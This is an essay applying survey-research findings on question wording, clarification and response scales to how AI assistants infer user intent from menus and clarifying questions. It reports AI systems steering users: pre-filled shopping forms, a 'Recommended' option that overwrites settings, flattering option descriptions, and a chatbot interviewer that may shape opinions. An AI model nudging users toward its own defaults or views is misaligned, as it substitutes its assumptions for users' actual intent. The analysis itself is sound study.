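# What survey methodology teaches about inferring user intent from structured prompts

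## Forms, clarifying questions and preference queries as survey questions

AI assistants increasingly ask users questions through forms and multiple-choice menus, then act on the answers. Suppose a facilities manager asks an assistant for a report on replacing an office building's gas boilers. The assistant asks whether the audience is executives, technical staff or general readers. The manager taps the first option and gets three pages on costs and payback periods. This answer doesn't clearly establish who will use the report. The board may well be the audience, but the manager may also have tapped "executives" because it was listed first, or because the board commissioned the report, even though the engineers will work from it.

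Survey methodology, the study of how to collect data by asking people questions, has dealt with this sort of puzzle for decades. A questionnaire, like the assistant's menu, fixes in advance what a person can say, and the researcher sees only which box the person ticked. The menu, like form fields, ratings and comparisons, is a structured prompt, meaning a request for input whose form the system sets. A clarifying question is one an assistant asks a user about a request, before or while acting on it. A preference query asks someone to rate, rank or choose between outputs or attributes, for instance to pick the better of two responses, in order to learn what they want. In both cases the assistant has to infer the user's intent, which is what the user wants done, including wishes the user has not stated or has not yet formed.

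### Structured prompts in late 2026

Google tested questionnaires in its search engine in autumn 2026. In early September, Schwartz (2026, *Google AI Mode Testing Paginated Responses With Skip Button*) described follow-up questions in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, that appeared one page at a time with a skip button. AI Mode turned the submitted answer into a new query in the same chat. Another test let users select several answers to one question (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode More Query Expansion Options*). In November, Patel (2026, *Google tests table-style questions in AI Overviews that lead to AI Mode*) found about three questions with selectable answers in AI Overviews, Google's AI-written summaries of search results. A button below the questions led to AI Mode. At the end of that month, Schwartz (2026, *Google AI Mode Follow-Up Questionnaire Style*) reported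 a version in AI Mode that resembled a multiple-choice questionnaire. These are trade-press reports of tests, so the format could easily change or disappear.

Patel likened the layout to that of ChatGPT, which already routinely shows such forms for shopping. For *The Form Before the Answer*, Ptacek collected 7,313 ChatGPT answers to 765 buying prompts from Germany, the UK and the US over two days in October 2026. Of these, 79.4% came with a form, which had 4.4 questions on average. In 86.5% of the forms, ChatGPT had already selected an answer to every question, so a buyer who submitted the form unchanged would send ChatGPT's own assumptions back to it. All 24 British forms about running shoes, for example, had "roads and pavements" already selected. Ptacek runs Rankscale, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, and the count covers what ChatGPT displayed, not what buyers did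 with it.

Coding agents, which read and change files and run commands on a user's behalf, have the best-documented question tools. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes a tool called AskUserQuestion. The company's model, Claude, writes both the questions and the options. The sample questions, about how to format the output and which sections to include, are close to the boiler case. Claude uses the tool most in plan mode, where it explores the code and asks questions before proposing a plan. Google's *Ask User Tool* describes a very similar tool in Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a text terminal.

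In *115/15*, the developer AndyAWD (2026) walked through the ask_question tool in Antigravity, another of Google's coding agents. The agent can place one option first and mark it "(Recommended)". In one example, the recommended option is to overwrite the user's current settings file.

OpenAI's agent Codex has a tool named request_user_input. In *Feat*, the note that accompanied the tool's code, Rao told the model to prefer a single question unless several independent decisions block its progress. A third-party guide, *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), describes a later version, still an alpha release in early September 2026, in which Codex keeps working while it waits for an answer. Claude and Gemini CLI stop until the user responds. Continuing to work saves time, but an answer can arrive after the agent has done some of the work that depended on it.

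| Tool | Questions per call | Options per question | Ways around the options | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskUserQuestion (Claude) | 1–4 | 2–4 | "Other" field, if the app's developer adds one | Anthropic |
| ask_user (Gemini CLI) | 1–4 | 2–4 | Free-text question type; user can dismiss the dialog | Google |
| ask_question (Antigravity CLI) | 1 or more | At least 2 | Automatic write-in field; user can skip | AndyAWD |
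| request_user_input (Codex) | 1–3 in the original version | Up to 32 in the alpha version | Automatic "Other" field; user can skip | Rao; *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* |

Deep research, the ChatGPT feature that reads many sources and writes a long report, may also ask clarifying questions before it begins. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* says these come with a research plan that the user can edit. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, an intermediate model clarifies the user's intent, and an intermediate model then rewrites the request and clarifications into a more detailed prompt for the research model. A tap on "executives" would therefore be interpreted once more before any research started. Developers who use the research model through OpenAI's programming interface get neither the questions nor the rewriting unless they build them.

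Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) explains why Claude asks users questions through menus. The team found answering in plain text needlessly slow and wanted to reduce the friction. An earlier design attached the questions to a finished plan, which confused Claude because the user's answers might contradict the plan. The case for the final tool rests on speed and on how well Claude handled it, not on whether users' answers became more accurate. Tapping an option takes equally little effort whether or not the user has thought about the question, and in Anthropic's format Claude receives only the question's text and the label the user chose.

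### Four steps behind one tap

Survey researchers commonly divide the work of answering into four steps, in an account that Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, take from Roger Tourangeau and colleagues. The respondent, the person answering a survey, begins with comprehension: working out what the question and its options mean. Retrieval follows, a search of memory for whatever bears on the question. In the judgment step the respondent combines what came to mind into an answer, and in the reporting step fits that answer to one of the options. (Eckman and colleagues call the last two integration and mapping.)

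The boiler exchange can go wrong at any of these stages. Comprehension fails if the assistant uses "audience" to mean the people who will use the report and the manager takes it to mean the people who asked for it. Survey researchers have studied this kind of failure by experiment. Retrieval fails if the manager understands the word but forgets that the board passes every building report on to a heating contractor. Judgment fails if the manager remembers both the board and the contractor but picks the first acceptable option without weighing them, a shortcut survey researchers call satisficing. Reporting fails if the manager correctly concludes that the board and the engineers will both read the report, but the menu accepts only one choice. It also fails when respondents edit an answer to avoid revealing something sensitive. For example, a manager who wants a private draft to practise on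 might prefer not to admit it.

People do not always take the steps in order. Eckman and colleagues note that reading the options can change how a respondent interprets the question or bring back more memories. Before seeing the three options, the manager might have thought of an audience as a department or a number of readers. The options make clear that the assistant is asking about expertise. This often helps, but a badly chosen list will change the respondent's interpretation just as much as a good one.

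All of these failures produce the same tap, but they need different fixes. A short definition would have helped the manager who misread "audience", and a write-in field would have helped the one with two sets of readers. Neither does much for a manager who is not trying. So an assistant that only suspects an answer is wrong does not yet know which fix to use.

The model also depends on there being something to retrieve, and the manager may never have considered who will read the report. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no view on the matter, and such an answer looks like any other.

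### Random error, bias, reliability and validity

Some errors cancel out over repetition and others do not. Take a question with a numerical answer, such as a budget, and imagine that a user could answer it many times, each time afresh. Each answer *x* is then a sum:

x = t + b + e

Here *t* is the budget the user has in mind, *b* is systematic bias, a shift that is the same every time, and *e* is random error, which varies from one occasion to the next and averages zero. Averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance of the random error by *n* but doesn't change the bias. If the user has $120 in mind and the form raises every answer by $20, a thousand answers will average close to $140. A menu of audiences contains no number to shift, but wrong taps may still be random, scattering over the options, or systematic, leaning towards one of them.

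Reliability is the degree to which repeated answers agree. Validity is the degree to which an answer measures what the asker means it to measure, which for an assistant is the user's intent. A manager who taps "executives" on Monday and "technical staff" on Tuesday, for the same report and the same readers, gives unreliable answers. A manager who always taps the first option gives perfectly reliable answers as long as the order stays the same, but they are of little use. Similarly, if a buyer never changes the selections in ChatGPT's pre-filled shopping forms, the answers will be exactly as consistent as ChatGPT's defaults. Repeating a question in the same form is therefore a poor test of whether the first answer was right, because it can expose random error but not bias.

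### The argument that collecting feedback resembles a survey

Eckman and colleagues wrote about training data rather than assistants. Developers pay labelers to judge material that a model then learns from. Some judgments are factual, such as whether a photo contains a bicycle. Others are responses to preference queries, such as which of several responses is most helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these judgments to train a model towards the responses people prefer. Labelers see a prompt and a fixed set of answers, much like respondents to a web survey. If they also go through the same mental steps as respondents, they should make the same kinds of errors, and survey research should be able to predict them. Eckman and colleagues expect opinion questions to be especially prone to these errors, because people often form an opinion only when someone asks for it.

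The best evidence Eckman and colleagues offer is a 2023 experiment by Kern and colleagues. Survey researchers already knew that people skim check-all-that-apply lists, and that separate yes/no questions make them consider each item. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned labelers to different versions of a task on hate speech and offensive language in tweets. One version asked for both judgments on a single screen, and another split them across two. Labelers with two screens flagged more of both. More flags alone would not show that the flags were right, but models trained on the two-screen labels also performed better on several metrics. So a prediction from survey research held for labelers, and following it improved the resulting model. Much of the rest of Eckman and colleagues' paper is hypotheses. They suspect, for instance, that following survey guidelines on plain wording would also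 improve labels, but they knew of no research that had tried it.

Eckman and colleagues also concede that surveys and labeling differ. Survey respondents answer many different questions and stop when the questions run out, whereas labelers make the same kind of judgment repeatedly and often decide when to stop. Respondents mostly answer questions about themselves, and labelers mostly judge something outside themselves, although human feedback blurs this line. Surveys are used to estimate quantities such as the share of adults without health insurance, while labels are collected to find patterns that predict labels for unlabeled material. Eckman and colleagues say that both need accurate answers and answers from the right range of people.

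A clarifying question from an assistant falls between a survey question and a labeling task. It is closer to a survey question because it asks about the user's own situation and there are only a few such questions to ask. It needs accurate answers as much as a survey does, but it has little need for a representative range of people, because only the user's answer counts.

### Where an assistant differs from a survey

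If some of a thousand survey respondents overstate their budgets and others understate them, the errors partly cancel in the average. An assistant with one answer from one user has no other answers to offset the error. One respondent's habit of always overstating budgets adds only a little random error to a large survey, provided that others err in the opposite direction, but for an assistant that serves only that person, the same habit is a bias, and repeating the question will not remove it.

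An assistant also has more freedom in how it words a question. Many surveys keep the wording fixed so that researchers can compare respondents' answers. The assistant doesn't need to compare the facilities manager with anyone, so it can ask about boilers and boards instead of "audience". This freedom shrinks when a company pools preference queries from many users to train a model that will serve all of them, because it then matters again whether the answers are comparable and who gave them.

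Survey respondents answer somebody else's questions and usually gain little by being accurate. The manager started the exchange, has already written a request that the assistant can read alongside the tapped answer, and will have to use the report. This is some reason to expect more careful answers, but not a guarantee, because the question delays the report the manager came for. The asker's interests can differ too. A survey researcher wants a good estimate, while a company that runs an assistant presumably wants to know what the user needs but may also want the user to keep using it. Patel read the questions in AI Overviews as one more way for Google to send people into AI Mode.

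The difference that helps assistants most is that users can correct mistakes after answering. In most surveys, nobody goes back to ask respondents what they meant. OpenAI says that deep research users can change the plan before the work starts and interrupt the work later. The plan also lets them check how ChatGPT interpreted their earlier answers. A manager who finds "payback period, for the board" in the plan can delete that line. But users can only correct mistakes they notice. A manager who gets three pages on payback periods can quickly see that the report is for the wrong audience. Other mistakes are harder to notice. The Codex guide gives the example of asking whether a renamed piece of code should stay compatible with software written for the old name. If the user answers incorrectly, nobody may find out until the older software stops working.

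## When user and system give the same words different meanings

People often misread a question without noticing. *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, Conrad and Schober's 2005 review of their own experiments, describes a telephone survey in which an interviewer asked whether the respondent had done any work for pay in the past week. The respondent was still getting paid, but school was out. The interviewer said, "It's your call," and carried on as though the answer were yes, but under the survey's definition it should have been no. Her training required her to leave the meaning of "work for pay" to the respondent.

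### Should the words stay the same, or the meaning?

That training follows standardized interviewing, which Fowler and Mangione set out in a 1990 book. Interviewers read each question exactly as written. If a respondent asks what a word means, the interviewer repeats the question or says something neutral, such as "Whatever it means to you." The aim is to stop interviewers from influencing the answers. If one interviewer explains "work for pay" broadly and another narrowly, their respondents will give different answers even when they do the same work. Survey researchers call such differences interviewer variance, and supporters of standardization judge interviews largely by how well they minimize it. They accept a definition only if every respondent hears it, and official definitions are usually too long to read to everyone.

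Suchman and Jordan objected to standardized interviewing because respondents do not always understand the same words in the same way. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) illustrates the dispute with a respondent who babysits for several families and has to say whether that is more than one job. The US government counts it as one. A strictly standardized interviewer may know this rule but can't pass it on, whereas Suchman and Jordan wanted interviewers to explain it in whatever words worked. Without that explanation, the babysitter could consistently answer "more than one" and be wrong each time. *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) summarizes the critique as a worry that standardization promotes reliable answers that are not necessarily valid.

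Conrad and Schober turned the critics' idea into a testable method they called conversational interviewing. Interviewers still read each question as written, but they may then say whatever helps the respondent understand it as its designers intended, either on request or when they suspect a misunderstanding. Despite its name, the method is not meant to build rapport or let the conversation wander.

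The method assumes that understanding a question includes knowing how its words apply to one's own situation. The babysitter knows what "job" means, but it is unclear how the word applies to working for three families a few evenings a week. Conrad and Schober call this a complicated mapping, and they argue that no single wording can prevent it for everybody, because the difficulty lies partly in the respondent's circumstances.

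Working interviewers rarely hold to either extreme. Conrad and Schober's review describes a study at a government facility committed to standardization, where only one of eleven interviewers followed the strictest version exactly. The other ten gave definitions on request or asked informative follow-up questions at least once per interview.

### Floor lamps, moving costs and cigarettes

Researchers usually can't know whether a survey answer is correct, so in Schober and Conrad's first experiment, published in 1997, professional telephone interviewers questioned people who answered on behalf of fictional characters. One question was whether Dana had bought any household furniture. The answer was plainly yes if the receipt was for an end table, but no if it was for a floor lamp, because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies floor lamps as lighting fixtures. When it was clear how the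 question applied to the character's situation, as with the end table, both techniques produced almost perfect accuracy. When it was complicated, as with the lamp, conversational interviewing increased accuracy by almost 60%, according to the abstract reprinted in Conrad's *Conversational Interviewing*. Schober and Conrad concluded that both sides of the dispute could be right, under different circumstances.

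Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) then tested which of the interviewer's freedoms mattered. They compared strict standardization with four kinds of conversational interviewing, again using scenarios with known answers. Two of the four kinds required interviewers to wait until the respondent asked for help, and two required them to read the official definition word for word.

| What the interviewer could do | Correct answers on complicated mappings |
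|---|---|
| Give no clarification | 28% |
| Read out the definition when asked | 59% |
| Explain in their own words when asked | 55% |
| Read out the definition, asked or unasked | 66% |
| Explain in their own words, asked or unasked | 87% |

Letting respondents ask questions roughly doubled accuracy. Letting interviewers use their own words added nothing when they had to wait for a request, but it added 21 percentage points when they could step in without one. One likely reason is that an interviewer who spots a particular confusion can go straight to the part of the definition that resolves it. Even under the most permissive rules, respondents asked about only 47% of the complicated mappings, and interviewers had to raise the rest themselves. The interviewers' paraphrases were accurate 93% of the time.

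The researchers deliberately made half the mappings in these scenarios complicated, so the figures measure how well clarification works when people need it, but not how often they need it. To learn how often they do, Conrad and Schober studied real households. Interviewers from Westat, a research company, telephoned 227 people twice, about a week apart, and asked the same ten questions about their homes and purchases. The first interview was always standardized. For the second, respondents were randomly assigned to a standardized interview (118 people) or a conversational one (109).

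Conrad and Schober had no records to check the answers against, so they looked at how many answers changed between the first and second interviews. When the second interview was conversational, 22% changed, compared with 11% when it was standardized. The 11% is normal for repeat interviews and probably reflects ordinary slips of memory and reporting. Because a changed answer is not necessarily a better one, they also examined the purchases that respondents listed after saying yes. Only 57% of those listed in the first interviews fitted the official definitions. The share was still 57% in standardized second interviews but rose to 95% in conversational ones.

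In one transcript from the study, a respondent said that five people lived in the home, then added that one of them, a sister, was at college. The standardized interviewer could only ask how many people the respondent would say lived there, and recorded five. A week later the conversational interviewer explained that people away at school did not count, and the answer became four.

The conversational interviewers began by telling respondents that official definitions might differ from their own ideas, and encouraged them to ask whenever they were unsure. The study therefore can't separate the effect of this warning from the effect of the explanations, and the warning alone may account for a good part of the combined effect. I don't think this matters much in practice, since an assistant could give the warning too.

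Misreadings also often leave the answer unchanged. In a study described in Conrad and Schober's review, Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad asked 125 New Yorkers questions from a US government survey on tobacco. The respondents then filled in a questionnaire about what the words had meant to them, and answered the survey again with the official definitions beside each question. Their understanding differed from the official one on at least one feature more than 59% of the time, but they corrected their answer in only 45% of those cases. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 27% of answers involved both a misreading and a mistake.

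The survey's opening question asked whether the respondent had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their life. Some people counted cigars, pipes or marijuana. Others left out cigarettes they had only puffed or had not bought themselves. These differences put 10% of respondents on the wrong path through the survey, as smokers or non-smokers. Differing definitions cause errors only when the disputed cases apply to the respondent, so someone who has never smoked anything will answer correctly under any of these definitions.

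### An option called "simple"

Suppose the facilities manager now asks a coding agent for a program to log the building's weekly gas-meter readings. The agent asks, "Simple or production-ready?" By "simple" it means a single script that someone starts by typing a command, with no backups and no checks on what they enter. By "production-ready" it means tests, error handling, backups and user accounts. The manager has never worked in software, so they take "simple" to mean that the caretaker can use the program without training, and they think "production-ready" sounds like something for a factory. They choose "simple" and get a program that the caretaker can't start because they don't know how to run a command.

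Someone will notice that mistake on the first morning, but the missing backups may go unnoticed until somebody loses a year of readings. The same misreading would have done no harm if the manager had wanted a throwaway log for one week and had been happy to type the command.

The survey evidence applies here with one important difference. In a survey, the designers' definition is correct because they set it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics decides whether a floor lamp is furniture, and the interviewer's job is to get the respondent to use the Bureau's definition. The agent has no such authority over what the manager wants, so teaching the manager how programmers use the word "simple" is only useful if it helps the agent find out what the manager needs.

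The agent decides what it will build for each option, so it can replace an option's label with its consequences: "One script, started by typing a command, no backups." It can also ask about the manager's circumstances and work out which option fits. The manager can answer "Who will enter the readings?" and "What happens if you lose them?" without knowing anything about software. The drawback is that the agent has to draw the right conclusion from the answers, whereas with spelled-out options the manager draws it.

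Hubbard and colleagues offer the closest survey evidence on labels. They repeated the household design with 490 respondents to a monthly American survey about the economy, re-asking five factual and five opinion questions at the end of the same call. Respondents changed 9.0% of their factual answers in conversational re-interviews and 6.8% in standardized ones. For opinions, the, figures were 27.8% and 19.7%. The effect on opinion questions came from explaining answer labels such as "extremely risky". On the questions where labels were explained, 40% of answers changed, compared with 23% in standardized re-interviews. Explaining terms in the question itself made no significant difference (20% compared with 17%).

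Hubbard and colleagues suggest that respondents can easily act on a new definition of a label, because they can keep the same opinion and pick a different option. This fits the manager, whose wishes would stay the same after reading a better description of "simple". However, the result rests on five questions, and there is no official list to check opinions against. A definition can also change an answer without making it more accurate. Telling people that "extremely risky" means an accident every time will steer most of them away from that option, whether or not they had misunderstood it. Hubbard and colleagues still found the pattern after dropping that question. Labelers who judge which response is more "helpful" also work with an undefined label.

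### Why people rarely ask what a question means

A manager who is unsure about "simple" could always ask, but making it easy to ask is not enough. People also need some reason to suspect that they have misunderstood. In 1999, Conrad and Schober tested the same questions and scenarios on a screen, where a single click brought up a definition. When they instructed people to request definitions to be sure of understanding correctly, people clicked for 83% of the complicated mappings. When they only told people that definitions were available, the figure was 23%. That is well below the 47% on the telephone, where respondents have to put their uncertainty into words and risk looking ignorant.

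Conrad, Couper and colleagues (2006), in *Use and Non-use of Clarification Features in Web Surveys*, also found that respondents rarely requested definitions, though they did so more often for technical terms and when one click was enough. Those who had obtained one definition went on to request more. In two laboratory experiments by Conrad, Schober and Coiner (2007), reported in *Bringing Features of Human Dialogue to Web Surveys*, web respondents answered more accurately if they could obtain clarification. For an assistant, the higher rate of requests for technical terms suggests that "simple" is a more dangerous label than "production-ready", because the manager might stop and check the technical-sounding phrase but see no reason to check the everyday word.

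Lind, Schober and Conrad (2001) found that showing survey respondents an irrelevant part of a definition made them more likely to look up the whole definition. The question was how many people lived in a house, and in the scenario one child was away at college. Some respondents saw the question alone. Others also saw the part of the definition that resolved their case, which excluded people away at school. A third group saw an irrelevant part, which said that live-in servants counted. Respondents clicked for the full definition 25.0% of the time with the question alone, 21.4% with the relevant part and 42.7% with the irrelevant part. Reading about servants apparently made respondents suspect that "living in a house" was more complicated than it looked.

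If it is clear which consequence matters to the user, an agent should state that one. If not, mentioning any unexpected consequence may prompt the user to look at the rest. The remark would need to be true and short, and the rest would have to be available for the user to open. I am less sure that this would keep working on someone who saw such remarks in every menu.

The comparison most relevant to assistants comes from Schober, Conrad, Ehlen and Fricker (2003), who gave two groups the same floor plan but different tasks. The plan showed two bedrooms and a den used as a bedroom. One group did a web survey and had to report the number of bedrooms, while the other did a web search and had to find the monthly rent in a table that listed prices by number of bedrooms. Both groups could click on "bedroom" for a definition. In complicated cases like this one, the searchers clicked 47.7% of the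 time and the survey group 23.4%. In a debriefing, 39% of the searchers remarked that the questions were tricky, needed attention to detail or depended on definitions.

Conrad and Schober attribute the gap to who starts the exchange and who suffers from a mistake. A survey respondent assumes that the researcher chose words a respondent would understand, and loses nothing by misreading them. A searcher starts the exchange to find out a rent, and gets the wrong figure if the number of bedrooms is wrong. Someone using an assistant also starts the exchange and suffers from a mistake.

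When the system asks a clarifying question, however, the roles reverse, and the user answers from personal knowledge, as in a survey. So the searchers' 47.7% may be too high for menus. But the searchers had no real apartment to rent, and people with real money or work at stake might check more often. Even if that figure is right, users would leave more than half of the complicated mappings unchecked, so an assistant can't wait for them to ask.

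### Signs that someone has misunderstood

People show signs of confusion even when they don't ask for help. Schober and Bloom (2004) examined only the exchanges from the 1997 experiment in which the respondent had not asked for clarification. When the mapping was complicated, respondents said "um" and "uh" more often, paused longer before answering and restarted their sentences more. They were also more likely to describe their circumstances instead of choosing an answer, such as saying "I bought a floor lamp" when the question called for yes or no.

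Such descriptions, which survey researchers call reports, are more useful than the other signs because they contain the facts needed to determine the correct answer. In the household study, an interviewer asked about expenses for home repair services, and the respondent said, "We've had some plumbing work done." The interviewer explained that only work by someone else counted. It turned out that nobody outside the household had ever worked on the inside of the house, so the answer became no.

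Without a write-in field, a menu gives users no way to describe their situation. With one, the manager might type "for the caretaker, who isn't good with computers", which gives the agent more information than either label could. If the agent then records only "simple", it makes the same mistake as a standardized interviewer who hears about the sister at college and just records five people in the home.

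People show more confusion when the other party can do something about it. Conrad, Schober and Dijkstra (2004) measured this effect in the Netherlands by comparing how long respondents looked away from the interviewer while answering a question about club membership. In conversational interviews, respondents looked away 28.3% of the time when their answer later proved unreliable and 15.4% when it proved reliable. In standardized interviews, the figures were 0% and 4.3%. However, the conversational interviewers did not clarify any more in response. Nobody had told them to treat looking away as a sign of uncertainty, and they may have been busy with their laptops.

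A computer can reliably measure how long people take to answer and use that to decide when to clarify a question. In an experiment by Ehlen (2005), people believed they were talking to an automated interviewer, but a human operator was playing recordings. The system offered clarification when a respondent answered unusually slowly, which suggested confusion, or unusually quickly, which suggested overconfidence. Respondents were then as accurate as when the system clarified everything. This held whether the system used one speed standard for everyone or a separate one for each age group.

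Survey researchers use the term paradata for records of how someone answered, such as response times, changed selections and clicks. An app that shows a menu could record these too, but they can help the model that wrote the question only if it receives them, and in Anthropic's format Claude does not. Response times are also ambiguous on their own. If the manager took ten seconds to tap "simple", they might have been puzzling over the word or distracted by a phone call.

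### Costs and influence

Clarification takes time but improves accuracy. In the household study, the median conversational interview lasted nine minutes, compared with five for the standardized one. In the 1997 laboratory experiment, conversational interviews took about three times as long as standardized ones, probably in part because half the mappings were complicated. Across the five conditions in the 2004 experiment, duration and accuracy correlated at .97, and each additional minute brought a 7% gain in accuracy.

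The extra time seems to bring less benefit in real homes. Over ten questions, the difference between 22% and 11% of answers means about one more changed answer per interview, and the interview takes four minutes longer. Some of that time went on explaining the technique, but more presumably went on explanations that nobody needed. In the conversational interviews that Conrad and Schober transcribed, interviewers clarified 143 of 165 questions, though respondents had asked for help with only six. The answer stayed the same for 76% of the clarified questions. Interviewers often recited part of the definition before the respondent had said anything.

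Interviewers who are better at judging when a respondent is confused waste less time on unnecessary explanations. Hubbard and colleagues tested how well interviewers could read a speaker's situation from tone of voice. High scorers finished their conversational re-interviews in 2.99 minutes and low scorers in 3.49, with no significant difference in how many answers changed. So even interviewers who are bad at noticing confusion can get the benefit of the method, but they take longer because they explain too much. An assistant also has to decide whether a given question is worth its time and the user's.

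Fowler and Mangione worried that interviewers who explain freely might influence answers by explaining wrongly, or each in their own way. In the household transcripts, interviewers gave accurate definitions for 116 of the 121 questions where they gave any, but only five interviewers were using the technique. In *Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects?*, West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) reported a larger test in a national face-to-face survey. They measured the similarity of answers collected by the same interviewer, which should rise if interviewers pull respondents in different directions. Conversational interviewing improved the answers. It raised this similarity rarely and only slightly, and the increases did not cancel out the gain.

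I find this reply convincing for human interviewers, but it doesn't transfer to AI models. Variance between interviewers reveals their influence because they push respondents in different directions, but developers may use a single model to question millions of users. If the model describes "production-ready" in flattering terms, every user sees the same description, and the variance between interviewers is zero. A developer would have to look for this bias another way, such as by randomly varying the description and comparing users' choices.

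Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment in which 2,243 American adults gave their views on immigration and tariffs, some of them to a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions. The chatbot drew out more information than the standard survey formats, but it may also have shaped the opinions people gave. It asked probing questions rather than defining terms, so the experiment bears only indirectly on clarification.

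### Testing questions in advance

Survey researchers try to find bad wording before a survey goes out through cognitive interviewing, a form of pretesting in which they ask a small number of people how they understood a draft question. The researcher may have them think aloud as they answer, or ask afterwards what they took "furniture" to include and why they chose a particular option. If several people have trouble with the same word, the researcher rewrites the question and tests it again. Web probing reaches more people by putting a few open questions of this kind in an online questionnaire.

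Pretesting works best when people misunderstand a question in the same way. The household study asked about moving expenses, and the official definition covered fees paid to professional movers. In 130 of the 139 misunderstandings that Conrad and Schober counted for this question, respondents included their own travel costs or the cost of moving themselves with a rented truck. Adding "professional" and "not including your own transportation costs" to the question might well have prevented nearly all of these misunderstandings.

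The furniture question can't be fixed this way, because respondents misunderstood 23 of the 26 components of its definition, and a wording that dealt with all of them would be too long to follow. Both questions came from government surveys whose sponsors had already pretested them. Conrad and Schober argue that pretesting can catch common misreadings but not idiosyncratic ones, since a researcher can't write a question to prevent a misunderstanding that nobody has yet had.

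Assistants face a harder version of the problem because a model often writes a question seconds before the user sees it, so no panel of testers can read it first. Developers could still pretest recurring labels, and "simple" must be among them. For everything else, the model would have to check its own wording. *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models available in late 2023, had to list up to five features of each of 262 survey questions that might lead respondents to interpret it differently. Current models are much stronger, but any model asked for five possible problems will tend to produce five, and a list of possible misreadings doesn't show which of them a particular user is making.

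### AI interviewers that clarify

AI interviewers could in principle combine the low cost of a web form with the flexibility of a conversational interviewer. Söderström and Shatte (2021) randomly gave some respondents a chatbot to help with a questionnaire that contained deliberately confusing items. Most users found it helpful, and it modestly improved data quality. The chatbot predates today's language models, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what is possible now.

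In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) studied how to help people who need it but don't ask. Their 32 participants answered multiple-choice questions while a system tracked their mouse movements and, through electrodes on two fingers, the electrical activity of their skin. When the signals suggested strain, a pop-up offered help. Participants who accepted could select any part of the question for a language model to explain. The system became much quicker to offer help after someone answered incorrectly without an offer, and much slower after someone declined help and answered correctly.

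For comparison, the same participants used versions that adjusted in the opposite direction or at random. Well-timed help raised accuracy from 41% to 62%, and the share of cases where the system missed someone who needed help fell from 50.9% to 22.9%. Every version offered the same kind of explanations, so this is good evidence that timing matters. It is weaker evidence about misread words, because the questions tested general knowledge. One asked how a turbocharger works, and an explanation of "turbocharger" nearly gives away the answer. The electrodes are not practical for assistants, though tracking mouse movements might be.

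Other experiments test the reverse, where the interviewer clarifies what the respondent meant, with mixed results. A review of AI voice interviewers, *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), reports that they can sensibly re-prompt people who give unclear answers. But *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024) compared an AI with student interviewers and found that the AI was responsible for 88% of the failures to follow up a surprising or unclear answer, despite an explicit instruction to do so. The AI had followed up such answers in earlier tests, and the researchers took the lapse as a reminder that small changes to a prompt can have unintended effects.

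The easiest way to check an interpretation is to state it and ask whether it is right. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a web survey of 1,800 Americans. In one condition, people typed answers in their own words, and a chatbot assigned each answer to a category and asked the respondent to confirm it. Depending on the question, respondents confirmed 92% to 96% of the chatbot's categories. Human coders who read a sample of the same answers agreed with only 61% to 91%.

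Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question. Some of it could instead arise because respondents know what they meant, while coders see only what they typed. But coders found that 10% to 40% of answers fitted none of the categories, and respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time. Many people seem to have accepted a category that did not fit.

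If the agent asks a manager "So you'd like the simple version?", the manager will probably say yes, and neither will learn what the other means by "simple". The agent would do better to write that the caretaker will have to type a command to start the program, because the manager can tell at once that this isn't what they want.

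## How the options on offer shape the answer

The range of options can change the manager's answer even when the manager understands every option. Suppose the agent building the gas-meter program asks how long to keep old readings, and offers 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. The manager has no firm view and picks 12 months because it seems cautious. If the agent had offered 1, 3, 5 or 10 years, the same manager might well have picked three years and thought of one year as the bare minimum.

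### What people read into a list

Strack and Schwarz (2023), in *Asking Questions*, explain this by treating a questionnaire as a conversation. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in a conversation assume the others are cooperating. In his account, cooperative speakers follow four maxims: give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), tell the truth (quality), stick to the point (relevance) and be clear (manner). People use these maxims both to interpret questions and to choose answers. For example, "New York" is a useful answer when a foreign colleague asks a New Yorker where they live, but someone at a New York university would need to hear the neighborhood.

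People answering a questionnaire can't ask what a question means, as they could in conversation, so they rely more heavily on its clues. The answer options are among the clearest of these. The researcher may have chosen them for convenience, but respondents assume each one is there for a reason.

*Response scales* (Schwarz and colleagues, 1985) showed this effect by asking 132 adults how much television they watched each day. One group's scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". Both scales let people report watching more than two and a half hours. On the low scale 16.2% did so, compared with 37.5% on the high scale, according to the full results in Schwarz and Hippler's *Response alternatives* (1990). With only about 65 people per scale, the true gap could be between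 roughly 7 and 36 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

Schwarz and Hippler attribute the gap to memory. People don't store each evening of television separately, so they can't count the hours and have to estimate. They assume the researcher knows how much people usually watch and that the middle of the scale is about average, and they estimate their own viewing relative to it. Two other findings fit this explanation. The scale had a stronger effect when people answered for someone else, whose habits they remembered less well, and it had no effect when they could look through a program guide first.

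The scale also changed what people concluded about themselves. Those who used the low scale often landed near the top of it, and they later described television as a more important part of their leisure time. People who read the answers draw similar conclusions. Physicians were more likely to suspect a serious condition from a symptom that occurred "twice a week" if the patient had reported it on a low-frequency scale. *Response scales as frames of reference* (1991) found that experienced doctors were as likely to be swayed as first-year medical students. This matters when one model asks the question and another acts on the answer, as in OpenAI's deep research, because an answer such as "twelve months" means something different if it was the longest period on offer.

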